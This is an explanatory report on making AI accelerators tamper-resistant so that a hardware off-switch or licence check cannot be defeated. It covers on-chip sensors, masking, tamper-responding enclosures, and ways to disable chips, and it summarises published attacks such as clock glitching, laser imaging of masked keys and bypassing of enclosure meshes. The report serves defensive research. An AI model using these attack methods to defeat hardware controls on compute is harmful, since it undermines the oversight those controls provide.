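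One circuit can detect several kinds of disturbance. *Design-Agnostic Distributed Timing Fault Injection Monitor with End-to-End Design Automation* (He, Su and Yang, 2025) describes a monitor that sends a signal through a chain of logic gates and adjusts the chain until the signal takes as long as one clock pulse. If an attacker changes the clock, or slows the gates with a voltage dip, an electromagnetic pulse or heat, the two times no longer match and the monitor raises an alarm within the same clock cycle. A single monitor detects nine of the 12 types of clock glitch that the researchers identified, and a pair detects all 12. On 65-nanometre test chips, each monitor took up 1,500 square micrometres and drew up to 1.12 milliwatts.

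A sensor measures conditions only at its own location, so it can miss a coil or laser that disturbs a small area elsewhere on the chip. The RP2350's glitch detectors failed in this way. *Electromagnetic fault injection* (2014), a study of a microcontroller, had already concluded that electromagnetic pulses could bypass some defences against clock and voltage glitches.

The number of sensors needed rises steeply as the disturbance gets smaller. If a disturbance sets off any sensor within a distance *r*, a square grid leaves no gaps as long as each sensor covers an area of at most 2*r*². For an H100's 814 square millimetres, this gives:

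| Reach of the disturbance | Sensors needed |
|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | About 400 |
| 0.1 millimetres | About 40,000 |
| 1 micrometre | About 400 million |

If each sensor had the same size and power draw as He and colleagues' monitor, 40,000 of them would occupy about 7% of the die and draw up to 45 watts. Sensors made on a newer process would be smaller, and covering only the circuits that enforce the licence would take far fewer of them.

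Laser sensors must either be packed closely together or share a detector among many transistors. He and colleagues cite three designs that increased the protected area by 28%, 20% and 3%. They consider the sensors sufficient against most laser attacks, partly because these attacks are expensive and complex. Laser equipment is now available for $500, which weakens that argument.

Sensors can also show where an attack is happening. *Programmable RO (PRO)* (2021) describes an experiment in which 36 sensors spread over an FPGA identified the region where a power disturbance began. The chip could then respond in that region alone.

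More sensors also mean more false alarms. For a chip with 2,000 sensors to average five years between false alarms, each sensor has to average 10,000 years. The consequences depend on the response, which can range from ignoring the alarm to resetting the chip or permanently disabling it, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *What Makes A Chip Tamper-Proof?*

Someone who wants to sabotage the chip could set off the alarm. *Writing a Good Security Paper for ISSCC (2025)*, a guide for researchers submitting to a leading chip conference, asks designers to explain how they would prevent this. Other attackers may want to disable the sensors. According to *Silent Blindness* (2026), researchers have done this on real chips by lowering the supply voltage.

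### Duplicated logic and random delays

A chip can also check a computation by doing it twice and comparing the answers. Using two copies of the circuit roughly doubles the area, and running one copy twice halves its speed. Neither drawback matters much for a licence check that runs briefly once a day or once a month, but duplicating a whole accelerator would be far too expensive.

Designers can place the two copies of a circuit apart or run one slightly later, so that a single disturbance is less likely to cause the same error in both. Some computations can be checked with less overhead than duplication. An AES circuit cited by He and colleagues has built-in checks that are effective against any fault in the cipher, but other circuits would need their own checks. General-purpose processors are especially difficult to check because they can run any program.

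Smartcard programmers also learned to deduct one of the permitted PIN attempts before checking the PIN, because some attackers had guessed repeatedly by preventing the card from recording wrong guesses. A careful program restores the attempt only if the PIN is right. An off-switch could similarly deduct work from its allowance before letting the work start.

Random delays make it harder to time a fault. Suppose a glitch works 2% of the time if it hits one particular clock cycle, and the chip first waits a random 0 to 999 cycles. The success rate falls to 1 in 50,000. At one attempt per second, the average time to succeed rises from 50 seconds to 14 hours. Delays also make power recordings harder to average, because the recordings no longer line up. The protection disappears if a side channel reveals when the delay ends, as it could on the RP2350.

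### Encrypted memory and buses

Encryption protects data on wires that an attacker can reach, such as those between a processor and its memory. The DS5002, a security processor from the mid-1990s, encrypted its memory one byte at a time. The researcher Markus Kuhn defeated it by trying the 256 possible values of a byte until the processor did something visible, which revealed how that value decrypted. He repeated this until he could encrypt a short program that made the chip output its whole memory.

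Modern systems encrypt larger blocks, so an attacker can't try every value. But as the interposer attacks on servers showed, the encryption also has to vary between writes, and the processor has to check that the data is current. It can do this by keeping a counter for each block and protecting the counters with a tree of checksums whose root stays on the die. The extra memory traffic slows the processor.

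Encryption is less useful inside the chip. A processor has to decrypt data before using it, so both the data and the key exist unencrypted somewhere on the die.

### Keys from manufacturing variation

A common type of physically unclonable function derives its key from static memory. Each memory cell has two halves that are designed to be identical but differ slightly. When the power comes on, the stronger half usually determines whether the cell settles at 0 or 1. A block of cells therefore produces a pattern that differs between chips but is nearly the same each time a given chip powers on.

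The cells' values can vary slightly between start-ups, and one wrong bit makes a key useless. Suppose each cell gives the wrong value 10% of the time. If the chip takes a majority vote of 15 cells for each key bit, each bit will be wrong at about one in 30,000 start-ups. A 256-bit key will still be wrong at about 0.9% of start-ups, so real products need stronger error correction.

This defence works well against someone who images the fuses or flash memory of a dead chip, because the key isn't stored there, but less well against someone who can observe a running chip. *Tamper Resistance* notes that some part of the chip has to read the key, so an attacker can try to probe it at that point. A change in the manufacturing process can also make the chips too similar, since factories try to eliminate the variation the key depends on.

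Some companies promise further defences, such as a circuit that gives a different, unpredictable response to every challenge. Researchers have used machine learning to predict the responses of leading designs of this type.

### Masking

Most of these defences work only against attacks that the designer anticipated. Anderson advised on the security of the ProASIC3, an FPGA with defences against the attacks known in 2001. Skorobogatov later read its encryption keys by recording the faint light from its transistors with a detector sold to amateur astronomers.

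Masking depends less on how information leaks. It splits each secret bit into random pieces called shares. To split a bit *x* into three shares, the chip picks two random bits, *r*₁ and *r*₂, and calculates the third:

*r*₃ = *x* ⊕ *r*₁ ⊕ *r*₂

The exclusive-or of all three shares is *x*. For each value of *x* there are four equally likely sets of shares:

| Secret bit | Possible shares (*r*₁*r*₂*r*₃) |
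|---|---|
| 0 | 000, 011, 101, 110 |
| 1 | 001, 010, 100, 111 |

Suppose an attacker finds that *r*₁ = 0 and *r*₃ = 1. The full set could be 011, which makes the secret 0, or 001, which makes it 1. Both are equally likely, so the attacker has learned nothing about the secret. The same is true of any two shares, because if you cover one position in the table, each row contains the pairs 00, 01, 10 and 11 exactly once. With more shares, a single missing one still leaves both values of the secret equally likely.

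The chip also has to calculate with the shares without putting the secret back together. It can invert a secret bit by flipping one share. Combining two secrets *a* and *b* with a logical AND is harder, because the answer depends on every share of *a* multiplied by every share of *b*. With three shares each, that makes nine products. Adding the products carelessly could reveal a secret on a single wire, so the chip mixes in fresh random bits as it adds them.

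### What the t-probing model proves

Several early versions of masking had no proof of security, and attackers broke some of them. *Private Circuits* (Ishai, Sahai and Wagner, 2003) introduced a model for proving how much protection masking gives. In this model, the attacker can read the exact values of up to *t* wires in each clock cycle. The probes stay still during a cycle, but between cycles the attacker can move them and choose new inputs based on everything learned so far.

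The researchers showed how to turn any circuit into a larger one that does the same job and is secure in this model. They proved that someone who knows only the circuit's ordinary inputs and outputs could produce fake probe readings with exactly the same probabilities as the real ones. The probes therefore reveal nothing beyond those inputs and outputs, no matter how much computing power the attacker has.

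The size of the new circuit grows at most in proportion to the number of gates in the original and to the square of *t*. The basic version uses 2*t* + 1 shares per bit, and a small change reduces this to *t* + 1. Secrets that stay in memory need a construction designed for 2*t* probes, because an attacker could read *t* shares at the end of one cycle and *t* more at the start of the next.

Ishai and colleagues estimated that many ciphers need only 1,000 to 10,000 gates. Even if masking made such a circuit 100 times larger, it would have at most a million gates, a tiny part of an accelerator with 80 billion transistors. Masking every signal on the accelerator would be impractical. Coron and Spignoli's *Secure Wire Shuffling in the Probing Model* describes an alternative whose running time grows with *t*, the number of probes it must resist, instead of *t*², but for AES it is faster than masking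 only when *t* is about 6,000 or more.

The proof does not cover an attacker who can read every wire. Ishai and colleagues explain that protecting against such an attacker is impossible in general, because it would mean hiding a program's secrets from someone who can see all its workings.

The 2003 model also assumes that an attacker's probes can read wires but not alter them. *Private Circuits II*, by Ishai, Prabhakaran and colleagues, extends the approach to attackers who alter wires, using a circuit that erases its memory if it detects serious tampering. The designs in both papers are meant to protect secrets, but neither guarantees that an altered off-switch will still stop the processor.

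### Reading all the shares at once

In *Real-World Snapshots vs. Theory*, Krachenfels, Ganji and colleagues (2020) used laser logic state imaging to read, at once, hundreds of registers (small groups of storage cells inside the processor). A limit on the number of probes had seemed realistic before this, because the most advanced commercial probing station had only eight needles.

The researchers attacked masked versions of AES on a 60-nanometre FPGA. With three shares, they read these values for the first byte of the key:

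| | Value |
|---|---|
| Share 1 | 10100110 |
| Share 2 | 00101000 |
| Share 3 | 00111001 |
| Exclusive-or (the key byte) | 10110111 |

They recovered the full 128-bit key in three tests:

| Version | Did they know where the key registers were? | Imaging time | Estimated rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 shares | Yes | 65 minutes | $325 |
| 5 shares | Yes | 108 minutes | $540 |
| 2 shares | No | 24 hours | $7,200 |

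In the third test, the researchers took snapshots in 12 successive clock cycles. Using knowledge of how the AES circuit moved its data from one cycle to the next, software took under two hours to work out which registers held the key. In simulations, the same method worked with up to seven shares.

The mathematical proof is still correct, but *t* no longer measures how hard an attack is. The number of noisy power recordings an attacker needs grows exponentially with the number of shares, whereas the work needed with snapshots of known registers grows only in proportion to it. Going from three shares to five raised the number of fresh random bits needed in every clock cycle from 84 to 230, but added only 43 minutes to the attack.

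The attacker has to stop the clock during each scan, or find a chip that leaves the shares in its registers after it finishes. Clearing the registers immediately would remove the second option. An internal clock makes the first harder, though Krachenfels and colleagues think an attacker could cut its wires with a focused ion beam. They propose four defences:

- An opaque coating on the back of the chip, with circuits that detect its removal.
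- Internal voltage regulators, because the method requires the attacker to make the supply voltage ripple.
- Temperature sensors that detect the laser's heat and keep working when the main clock stops.
- Storage that moves each bit at random among several possible cells, so that the attacker doesn't know which cell to read.

The researchers knew of no existing scheme for moving bits in this way. A scheme with *k* possible cells for each of *n* bits would need *k* × *n* cells, plus circuits to keep track of them.

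*LaserEscape* (2024) describes a related defence on a 28-nanometre FPGA. Sensors next to the protected registers detect the laser, and the chip then moves the registers elsewhere. In *Self-timed Sensors for Detecting Static Optical Side Channel Attacks*, Roy, Farheen and colleagues propose sensors that do not depend on the main clock.

### Guarding the back of the chip

Most shields protect the front of the chip because smartcard attackers used to come from that side, and because a factory can make a shield from the metal layers already there. The back of most chips is plain silicon, with no wiring to make a shield from. In 2019, Rahman and colleagues wrote that no effective defence existed against probing from the back.

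Ordinary light sensors can't detect the infrared light used for imaging. They work because light frees electrons in silicon, but this infrared light has too little energy to do that, which is also why it can pass through the chip.

An opaque coating would block the light, but an attacker could polish it off. The chip therefore has to check that the coating is still there, for example by shining light at it from inside the silicon and measuring the reflection. Krachenfels and colleagues' study of thermal laser stimulation points out that the sensors for this check use too much power to protect a key memory running on a small battery. Another proposal adds tiny pyramids that scatter the reflected light, but these suit only chips made on a special type of silicon wafer.

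A coating on the back of an accelerator must also let heat out, because the chip is cooled from that side. At 700 watts, an H100 gives off about 86 watts per square centimetre. Ordinary plastic conducts heat so poorly that a layer 10 micrometres thick would make the die about 43 °C hotter. The coating would have to conduct heat much better than plastic while still blocking infrared light.

### From smartcards to accelerators

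Most of the published experience with these defences comes from chips that are smaller and cooler than an accelerator:

| Defence | Where designers have used or tested it |
|---|---|
| Active shields | Smartcards |
| Clock and voltage sensors | Smartcards, microcontrollers and 65-nanometre test chips |
| Sensors for optical probing | A 28-nanometre FPGA |
| Repeated checks and random delays | Microcontrollers |
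| Masking | Bank cards and FPGAs |
| Physically unclonable functions | Low-cost chips and FPGAs |
| Memory encryption | Microcontrollers and large server processors |

Memory encryption is therefore the defence with the clearest public record on large, hot, advanced processors, and researchers have repeatedly broken it there. Intel came close to adding another defence in 2022, when it announced a circuit for detecting glitches. That circuit is in the chipset that accompanies its 12th-generation Core processors, a separate and much cooler chip.

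Accelerators may have other defences that outsiders don't know about. Semiconductor Engineering reports that companies avoid describing their tamper protection because the details would help attackers. One of its interviewees says that a $5 chip can have top-of-the-line protection, so the price of the components should not prevent similar protection in an accelerator that costs thousands of times as much.

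Operating conditions are a more serious obstacle. He and colleagues tested their monitor from −40 to 125 °C, but only up to 1.26 gigahertz, while an H100 can run at nearly 2 gigahertz. Sensors that detect a laser's heat would also have to distinguish it from the heat of AI workloads starting and stopping across the die. Rahman and colleagues warn that a badly chosen threshold can make such sensors miss a low-power laser. Raising the threshold to avoid false alarms makes that more likely.

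## Could a tamper-responding enclosure protect an AI accelerator?

A tamper-responding enclosure could go around an existing accelerator, even one that wasn't designed to resist attack, whereas shields and sensors inside the chip have to be designed in before it is made. The enclosure would detect anyone trying to get a needle, coil or microscope near the chip, and respond before they could use it.

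Banks have relied on tamper-responding enclosures for decades. A hardware security module (HSM) is a small computer that holds cryptographic keys, such as those used to check customers' PINs, and erases the keys if it detects an intrusion. Unlike a smartcard, which protects a single chip, an HSM protects a whole circuit board. Accelerators are larger and hotter than HSMs. A thief also has little use for an HSM without its keys, but would want an accelerator for its computing power.

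### How IBM's modules detect an intruder

An attacker could bypass the lid switches on early modules by cutting through the case. By about 2000, the better products had their core set in a block of hard, opaque epoxy. But *Tamper Resistance* explains that a patient attacker could scrape the epoxy away with a knife and place a probe on a chip. High-end modules therefore surround the electronics with a barrier that senses damage.

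IBM's µABYSS system of the mid-1980s had loops of thin wire wound around the device and embedded in epoxy. Drilling or cutting would break the wire and erase the keys. But an attacker could expose the wire without breaking it by sandblasting slowly, then connect a bypass around the section to be removed. IBM's next major product, the 4753, used a membrane printed with conductive ink instead of wire.

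The 4758 had four overlapping zigzag conductors inside a urethane sheet. IBM set the sheet in a chemically similar material, so that an attacker cutting into it would struggle to find the conductors, let alone connect to them. *Tamper Resistance* reports that the 4765, a successor, is not hugely different. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (Staat, Tobisch and colleagues, 2021) describes another successor, the 4767, as a plug-in card with a mesh and sensors for voltage and temperature.

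The module monitors its mesh for breaks, short circuits and changes in resistance. A battery keeps the sensing circuit and the key memory running when the module is unplugged. If the mesh changes too much, the module erases the keys (zeroisation). Removing the battery doesn't help the attacker, because the keys disappear when the memory loses power.

Small changes are hard to detect. Götte and Scheuermann (2022), in *Can’t Touch This*, consider a mesh 100 millimetres square. An attacker who bypasses a patch 5 millimetres square changes the resistance by about

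(5 × 5) / (100 × 100) = 0.25%

In a copper mesh, a temperature change of less than 1 °C has the same effect, so the module has to measure the resistance precisely and correct for temperature. This would be harder next to an accelerator, which heats up and cools down with its workload.

Keys can also be hard to erase. One security module held the same master keys for so many years that they left a permanent imprint on its memory. When the module was switched on again, about 90% of the relevant bits returned to their old values, which was enough to recover the keys. Static memory can also keep its contents without power for several seconds below about −20 °C, and for minutes at the temperature of liquid nitrogen, so good modules treat extreme cold as an attack.

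### Making the enclosure part of the key

An HSM's battery has to last as long as the module does. In 2018 Vincent Immler and colleagues proposed an enclosure that can protect a key without a battery. It contains a mesh of many conductors, and each neighbouring pair has a small capacitance, or ability to store electric charge, which varies slightly between enclosures because of random differences in manufacturing. The device measures these capacitances when it starts up and derives a key from them, much as some chips derive a key from their static memory.

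That key decrypts the device's other secrets. Drilling through the enclosure while the power is off changes the capacitances, so the device derives the wrong key at the next start-up and the secrets stay permanently encrypted.

*The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (2022) describes a conflict in this design between tolerating ordinary environmental changes and detecting tampering. For example, if the device can correct up to 20 wrong bits to allow for temperature changes, an attack that changes only 15 bits leaves the key intact. Götte and Scheuermann write that the design also covers a limited area of circuit board, leaves little height for components, and needs expensive measuring circuits.

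*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers this kind of enclosure for accelerators. Its proposal, flexHEG, would seal accelerators in an enclosure with a small processor that checks how the owner uses them. Petrie and Aarne point out that deriving a key might take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks on a running device. A design that had to respond within milliseconds would still need active sensors, which require power.

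### Listening for a needle

A mesh has to wrap tightly around whatever it protects. Staat and colleagues wanted to protect an entire server, so they used radio waves. They put two antennas inside a metal case and measured how signals between 2 and 9 gigahertz travelled from one to the other. The signals bounce off everything in the case, so a new object changes the measurement. The system compares each measurement with a reference taken when the case was known to be intact, and raises an alarm if the difference exceeds a threshold.

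A robot inserted metal needles through holes in the lid. In an empty box, the system could detect needles only 0.1 millimetres thick once they were 16 millimetres inside. A running server was more difficult because its fans moved and its temperature changed. Staat and colleagues recorded its normal behaviour first, then ignored the 30% of frequencies that had varied most. Over ten days, with needles 1 millimetre thick and 40 millimetres deep, they compared a laboratory instrument with radio chips that cost less than $5 each:

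| Equipment | Needle positions detected, out of 117 |
|---|---|
| Laboratory instrument | 114 to 116 |
| Cheap radio chips | 90 to 108 |

The researchers set the threshold so that no normal measurement would have triggered an alarm. The 117 positions exclude about 50 others, nearly all in parts of the server that the radio waves hardly reached. More antennas might cover those areas, but the space close to the walls, which can include the underside of the main circuit board, is naturally insensitive. The tests used only metal needles, and the researchers say tools containing less metal need careful study.

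In *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*, Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues (2025) describe a prototype that deals with some other weaknesses. They worried that an attacker could build a copy of the protected computer, learn how the radio signal should look, and transmit a false one, so they installed a panel of 64 small reflectors in a desktop computer. Each reflector has two settings, which lets the panel change the radio pattern in ways the attacker cannot predict.

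They also wanted to use less of the radio spectrum, because a signal 7 gigahertz wide may interfere with regulated services. At that width their system detected a needle at all 250 positions they tried. At 20 megahertz, with the panel fixed, it missed 77% of them even at a favourable frequency. With 50 random panel settings at the same frequency, it missed between 36% and 70%. The researchers developed a way to choose good settings without knowing where an attack would come from, but an attacker needs only one position that the system misses.

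### A mesh that spins

Götte and Scheuermann took a cheap, coarse mesh and made it hard to touch by spinning it. The computer inside stays still while the mesh rotates around it. An attacker has to work on a moving target or slow it down, and an accelerometer on the mesh detects any slowing by measuring the acceleration

*a* = ω²*r*

where ω is the speed of rotation in radians per second and *r* is the distance from the axis. At 1,000 revolutions per minute and 10 centimetres from the axis, *a* is about 110 times the acceleration of gravity. Halving the speed reduces it to a quarter, which even an ordinary sensor can detect. Vibration should rarely cause a false alarm, since even a car crash at 30 kilometres per hour subjects the car's structure to only about 10 times gravity.

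Götte and Scheuermann's prototype spun at more than 1,000 revolutions per minute while clamped to a workbench, and its power supply and data link kept working. It had room for one or two Raspberry Pi computers, but not for a server's circuit board. The mesh moves slowly near the shaft, which leaves a weak spot that a finished product would have to protect. They judged it infeasible to build a robot that could follow the mesh and disable it, but nobody tested this estimate.

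### Erasing a key may not stop the chip

All of these designs detect an intrusion, but an off-switch also needs a response that stops the accelerator. Erasing keys does not affect a licence check that uses only a public key. A chip that loses its attestation key can no longer prove its identity, but it can still train AI models. An attacker could therefore open the enclosure, let it erase the keys, and then take their time disabling the licence check.

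Erasing a key could stop the chip if the chip couldn't run without it. Petrie and Aarne suggest encrypting either the chip's firmware (the low-level software that operates it) or the settings that the factory tuned for it. But an attacker who obtained one unencrypted copy of the firmware could unlock every chip that uses it, and a single employee of the manufacturer could leak that copy. Tuned settings might protect better if they differed from chip to chip and the attacker couldn't work them out by repeating the tuning.

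The alternative is to damage the chip so that it can never run again. Proposals include three kinds of damage:

- **Antifuses:** Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest spreading thousands or millions of antifuses through the chip and designing circuits, such as its multipliers, to stop working once they are set. Capacitors near the chip would store the energy to set them.
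- **Over-voltage:** Large capacitors would charge during normal operation and, after an alarm, discharge into critical parts of the chip to burn them out.
- **Reactive layers:** A material such as nanothermite, which releases intense heat when ignited, would destroy the chip physically.

Antifuses seem the best of these for a new chip. They are fairly simple to manufacture, create no obvious safety hazard, and can affect circuits all over the die. Reading them with an ion beam would not help an attacker, who would have to undo the damage to make the chip work again. Petrie and colleagues ask whether an automated ion beam could repair antifuses quickly, and recommend more research before anyone relies on them. If a single wire carried the signal that sets the antifuses, an attacker could cut it, so Petrie and Aarne propose several sensors that can trigger the response independently.

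Manufacturers can't add antifuses to a finished chip, but over-voltage needs no change to the die, so it would suit existing accelerators. However, the board's capacitors would resist a surge through the main power supply, just as they resist a glitch. Petrie and Aarne don't describe any test of the idea.

Physical destruction has some military precedent. *Tamper Resistance* mentions memory chips sealed in steel cans with just enough thermite to destroy them without letting gas escape. *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (BSides Las Vegas, 2025) reports a specialist explosives company's tests on NVIDIA's P100, an older data-centre accelerator. Some arrangements shattered the chip, but at least three of the eight tests did not destroy it. The speaker argued that destruction gives a stronger guarantee than erasing keys, which is true if the attacker wants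 the hardware. But the talk also lists permits, staff training, shipping approval and safe disposal among the requirements. A data centre with thousands of these explosive devices would also have to convince its insurers and fire service, and it is hard to see why a commercial buyer would accept them when antifuses could do the same job.

Whatever the method, the response has to finish before an attacker can stop it. Götte and Scheuermann point out that an attacker might smash the response circuit. They recommend making the circuit tough enough to finish responding, or making the protected computer so brittle that it breaks first.

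### Getting 1,200 watts out

An HSM's mesh and epoxy trap heat. Götte and Scheuermann estimate the effect for a heat-conducting epoxy layer 5 centimetres square and 5 millimetres thick:

thermal resistance = thickness / (conductivity × area) = 0.005 / (1 × 0.0025) = 2 °C per watt

If the processor inside the enclosure can be 60 °C hotter than the surrounding air, it can use only 30 watts, while an ordinary high-end cooler would allow about 600. This power limit restricts the speed of commercial HSMs. Götte and Scheuermann note that one of Thales's top models makes 20,000 signatures a second, while a single core of a laptop processor makes 36,000 using 2 watts.

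NVIDIA's B200 accelerator gives off up to 1,200 watts. Through the same epoxy layer, that would require a temperature difference of 2,400 °C.

Copper conducts heat about 400 times better. Petrie and colleagues calculate that 700 watts from an 820-square-millimetre die would cross a copper wall 2 centimetres thick with a temperature difference of about 42 °C. For 1,200 watts through the same area, the difference would be 73 °C, but about half that for the B200, which spreads its heat over two large dies. But a plain copper wall can't detect drilling. A mesh on the copper could, but it would need electrical insulation, which would trap heat as a plastic coating on the die would.

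Putting the boundary outside the cooler would be easier, as long as the coolant can cross it. If water warms by 10 °C as it passes through, removing 1,200 watts takes about 1.7 litres a minute. At 1 metre per second, that flow requires a pipe about 6 millimetres wide going in and another coming out. Those are large openings in an enclosure meant to detect needles a millimetre thick or less.

Petrie and Aarne suggest two ways to protect a liquid-cooled enclosure. A barrier inside each coolant pipe could let liquid through but block instruments. Alternatively, the coolant could circulate entirely within the enclosure and pass its heat through a metal wall to a second liquid outside. This leaves no opening for coolant, but a pump inside the enclosure would have to run for years without maintenance. For air cooling, they propose metal foam with no straight path through it, and a radio system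 to detect changes in the foam's shape.

The rotating mesh lets air through gaps between its strips, so the processor inside can use a normal cooler. Liquid cooling would be less convenient because the pipes would have to pass through the shaft along with the power and network cables.

No one appears to have published a test of a working data-centre accelerator sealed in a tamper-responding enclosure and run at full power. Petrie and colleagues mention a flexHEG prototype costing less than $5,000 per unit, but it was not meant to meet all their security requirements.

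### The price of a false alarm

If the enclosure responds to tampering by destroying the chip, a false alarm destroys the owner's accelerator, whereas after a false alarm in a bank's hardware security module (HSM), staff only have to reload the keys from a backup.

Suppose an operator has 100,000 accelerators, each in its own enclosure, and replaces any that a false alarm destroys. The alarms occur independently at a constant average rate:

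| Average time between false alarms, per enclosure | Accelerators destroyed per year | Share of the original fleet lost in five years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 10,000 | 39% |
| 100 years | 1,000 | 4.9% |
| 1,000 years | 100 | 0.5% |

Even if each enclosure had only one false alarm per century, false alarms would destroy nearly three accelerators a day across the fleet. Petrie and Aarne guess that owners might tolerate a cost increase of 1% to 2% in typical cases, or 5% if regulations required it. False alarms alone would add almost 5%, before the cost of the enclosures and the interrupted work.

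A manufacturer would struggle to prove that its enclosure averages 1,000 years between false alarms. To be 95% confident, it would need about 3,000 enclosure-years of testing without a false alarm, for example by testing 3,000 enclosures for a year. Staat and colleagues tested one server for ten days and chose a threshold that fitted the resulting data. They also warn that their experiment did not cover the full range of temperature, humidity, vibration and shock that a real system might be exposed to.

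The table also assumes that alarms are independent. In a data centre, one cooling failure or electrical fault could affect thousands of enclosures at once. A saboteur might try to do this deliberately, and Petrie and colleagues list resistance to such sabotage among their design requirements.

Stopping the accelerator first, and destroying it only if further evidence confirmed an attack, would reduce the damage from false alarms. But an attacker who knew about the delay could try to complete the attack during it, so the designer has to choose between losing more chips to false alarms and giving attackers more time.

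### Shipping and repair

Aircraft holds can get as cold as −40 °C, well below the temperature at which memory starts to retain its contents without power. A module that treats such cold as an attack may therefore destroy its keys in transit. Anderson's group bought security modules on eBay that no longer worked when they arrived.

The enclosure also needs power throughout the journey. Staat and colleagues say their system must treat a loss of power as a breach, because someone could have tampered with it while it was off. A conventional mesh uses so little power that a built-in battery can last for years, but the motor of a rotating mesh might use 10 watts. Götte and Scheuermann estimate that powering the motor for a 48-hour delivery would take the equivalent of five to ten laptop batteries.

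Manufacturers could avoid these problems by activating the enclosure only after installation, but a smuggler could then divert the accelerators in transit and never activate their enclosures. An enclosure that derives its key from its own capacitance can safely travel without power, since any damage will spoil the key. However, an unpowered enclosure cannot set antifuses or burn out a circuit. Someone could open it, remove the parts that would trigger the response, and then turn the accelerator on. Losing the key would stop them only if the accelerator couldn't run without it.

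Repairs create another opportunity for attack. A conventional HSM is sealed permanently, but accelerators fail often and their owners expect to fix or replace them. Götte and Scheuermann suggest that the operator could give a trusted technician a signed token to open one particular module during a set period. The module's cryptographic identity would then show that the technician had followed the procedure. This works if the owner wants to protect the module, but if the owner is the suspected attacker, someone else would have to issue the token and watch the repair.

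### Chip, board, tray or rack?

A larger enclosure is easier to build, but it puts more accelerators at risk. The next table assumes each accelerator uses 1,200 watts and has a 5% chance of failing in a year, independently of the others. It excludes heat from other components.

| Boundary | Accelerators inside | Heat to remove | Chance that none fails in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip, or board with one chip | 1 | 1.2 kilowatts | 95% |
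| Tray | 4 | 4.8 kilowatts | 81% |
| Rack | 72 | 86 kilowatts | 2.5% |

A boundary around the chip alone can protect it starting early in the supply chain, and an attacker would probably need tools such as a focused ion beam to get past it. But the boundary is directly in the path of the chip's heat and leaves little room for sensors, a battery or capacitors.

A rack has plenty of space and standard dimensions, so one enclosure design could suit several kinds of accelerator. But the owner would have to open the enclosure almost every year unless failed accelerators could be left inside, so Petrie and Aarne suggest including spares. Using spares would be easier in NVIDIA's 72-accelerator racks, which connect every accelerator through central switches, than in Google's systems, which connect each chip to its neighbours in a grid. An attacker who defeated the enclosure around an NVIDIA rack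 would gain 72 accelerators, and one false alarm could destroy all of them.

For an off-switch, an enclosure around a board with one accelerator looks like the best compromise. It leaves room for a cooler inside, and the owner can replace a failed board much as they do now. Petrie and colleagues made a similar choice in 2024. Enclosing a whole tray would make more sense if the coolant connections were too hard to protect on every board. Either enclosure could also surround a chip with its own defences, which would make it harder for an attacker to get an instrument close enough to attack those defences.

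Nobody has published an estimate of the cost of defeating a tamper-responding enclosure. In 2024, Petrie and colleagues said it was unclear whether states could break the best ones in use. By April 2025, Petrie and Aarne thought states probably could, but they still had no figure for the cost per device.

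## How is tamper resistance rated, and how have protected devices fared?

Someone choosing protection for an accelerator can check ratings from independent laboratories and how long similar protection has lasted elsewhere. One of the two main rating systems, FIPS 140, is a US government standard that lists the protections a device must have at each of four levels. The other, Common Criteria, is an international scheme in which a laboratory attacks the device and scores how hard each attack is.

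### The four levels of FIPS 140

FIPS 140 covers cryptographic modules, which are devices or programs that hold keys and use them. The current version, FIPS 140-3, is NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019). It is only a few pages long because it takes its requirements from an international standard, ISO/IEC 19790. AMD's *Zynq UltraScale+ MPSoC* (2024) and atsec's *FIPS 140-3 overview* (2019) summarise the physical requirements, which build on each other:

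| Level | What the module needs |
|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade components with an ordinary protective coating |
| 2 | An opaque covering, and seals or coatings that show tampering |
| 3 | A strong enclosure or coating, resistance to probing through openings, and sensors that erase keys if someone opens a cover or door |
| 4 | Sensors around the whole enclosure, and protection against injected faults |

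At level 3, the maker must also deal with abnormal temperatures and voltages, either by building in protection that responds to them or by showing through testing that the module stays secure. Level 4 requires the built-in protection. atsec's *FIPS 140-3 vs 140-2* (2024) adds that seals need unique identification from level 3 up, which makes it harder to replace a broken seal with a fresh one.

The step from level 3 to level 4 is much bigger than the others because IBM engineers proposed six levels and the standard adopted only the first three and the sixth. *Tamper Resistance* says that experts often found level 3 devices easy to attack, and that many of the better commercial products aimed for an unofficial "level 3.5". A level 3 certificate is therefore weak evidence of how well an accelerator would resist attack in a well-equipped laboratory.

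NIST warns that conformance "is not sufficient to ensure that a particular module is secure". An off-switch could meet the standard and still fail, for two reasons. The required response to tampering is to erase secrets, which would not stop a chip that checks licences with only a public key. The certificate also covers only what is inside a boundary the maker defines. If the boundary surrounds a small security controller, it excludes the wire that carries the controller's "stop" signal to the rest of the accelerator.

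Certificates also go out of date. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort* scheduled all certificates under the previous version, FIPS 140-2, to move to a historical list in September 2026, although agencies may keep using those modules in existing systems. FIPS 140-3 cites the 2012 edition of its underlying international standard, which ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2025) has replaced.

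### How Common Criteria scores an attack

In a Common Criteria evaluation, the manufacturer states what its product protects, and an independent laboratory tests those claims. For smartcards and similar chips, European laboratories score attacks on a scale called attack potential. ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), a draft update from the EU's cybersecurity agency, sets out the method.

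Each attack gets points for identification and for exploitation. Identification is the work of developing and demonstrating the attack. Exploitation is the work a different attacker, given full instructions, must do to repeat it on another copy of the product. A class break scores few points for exploitation.

| Factor | Possible ratings | Identification points | Exploitation points |
|---|---|---|---|
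| Time | Under an hour / a day / a week / a month; over a month; over four months | 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 | 0, 3, 4, 6, 8, 10 |
| Expertise | Layman, proficient, expert, several kinds of expert | 0, 2, 5, 7 | 0, 2, 4, 6 |
| Knowledge of the design | Public, restricted, sensitive, critical, critical+ | 0, 2, 4, 6, 9 | 0, 2, 3, 5, not practical |
| Access | Under 10, under 30, under 100, over 100 samples | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0, 2, 4, 6 |
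| Equipment | None, standard, specialised, bespoke, several kinds of bespoke | 0, 1, 3, 5, 7 | 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 |
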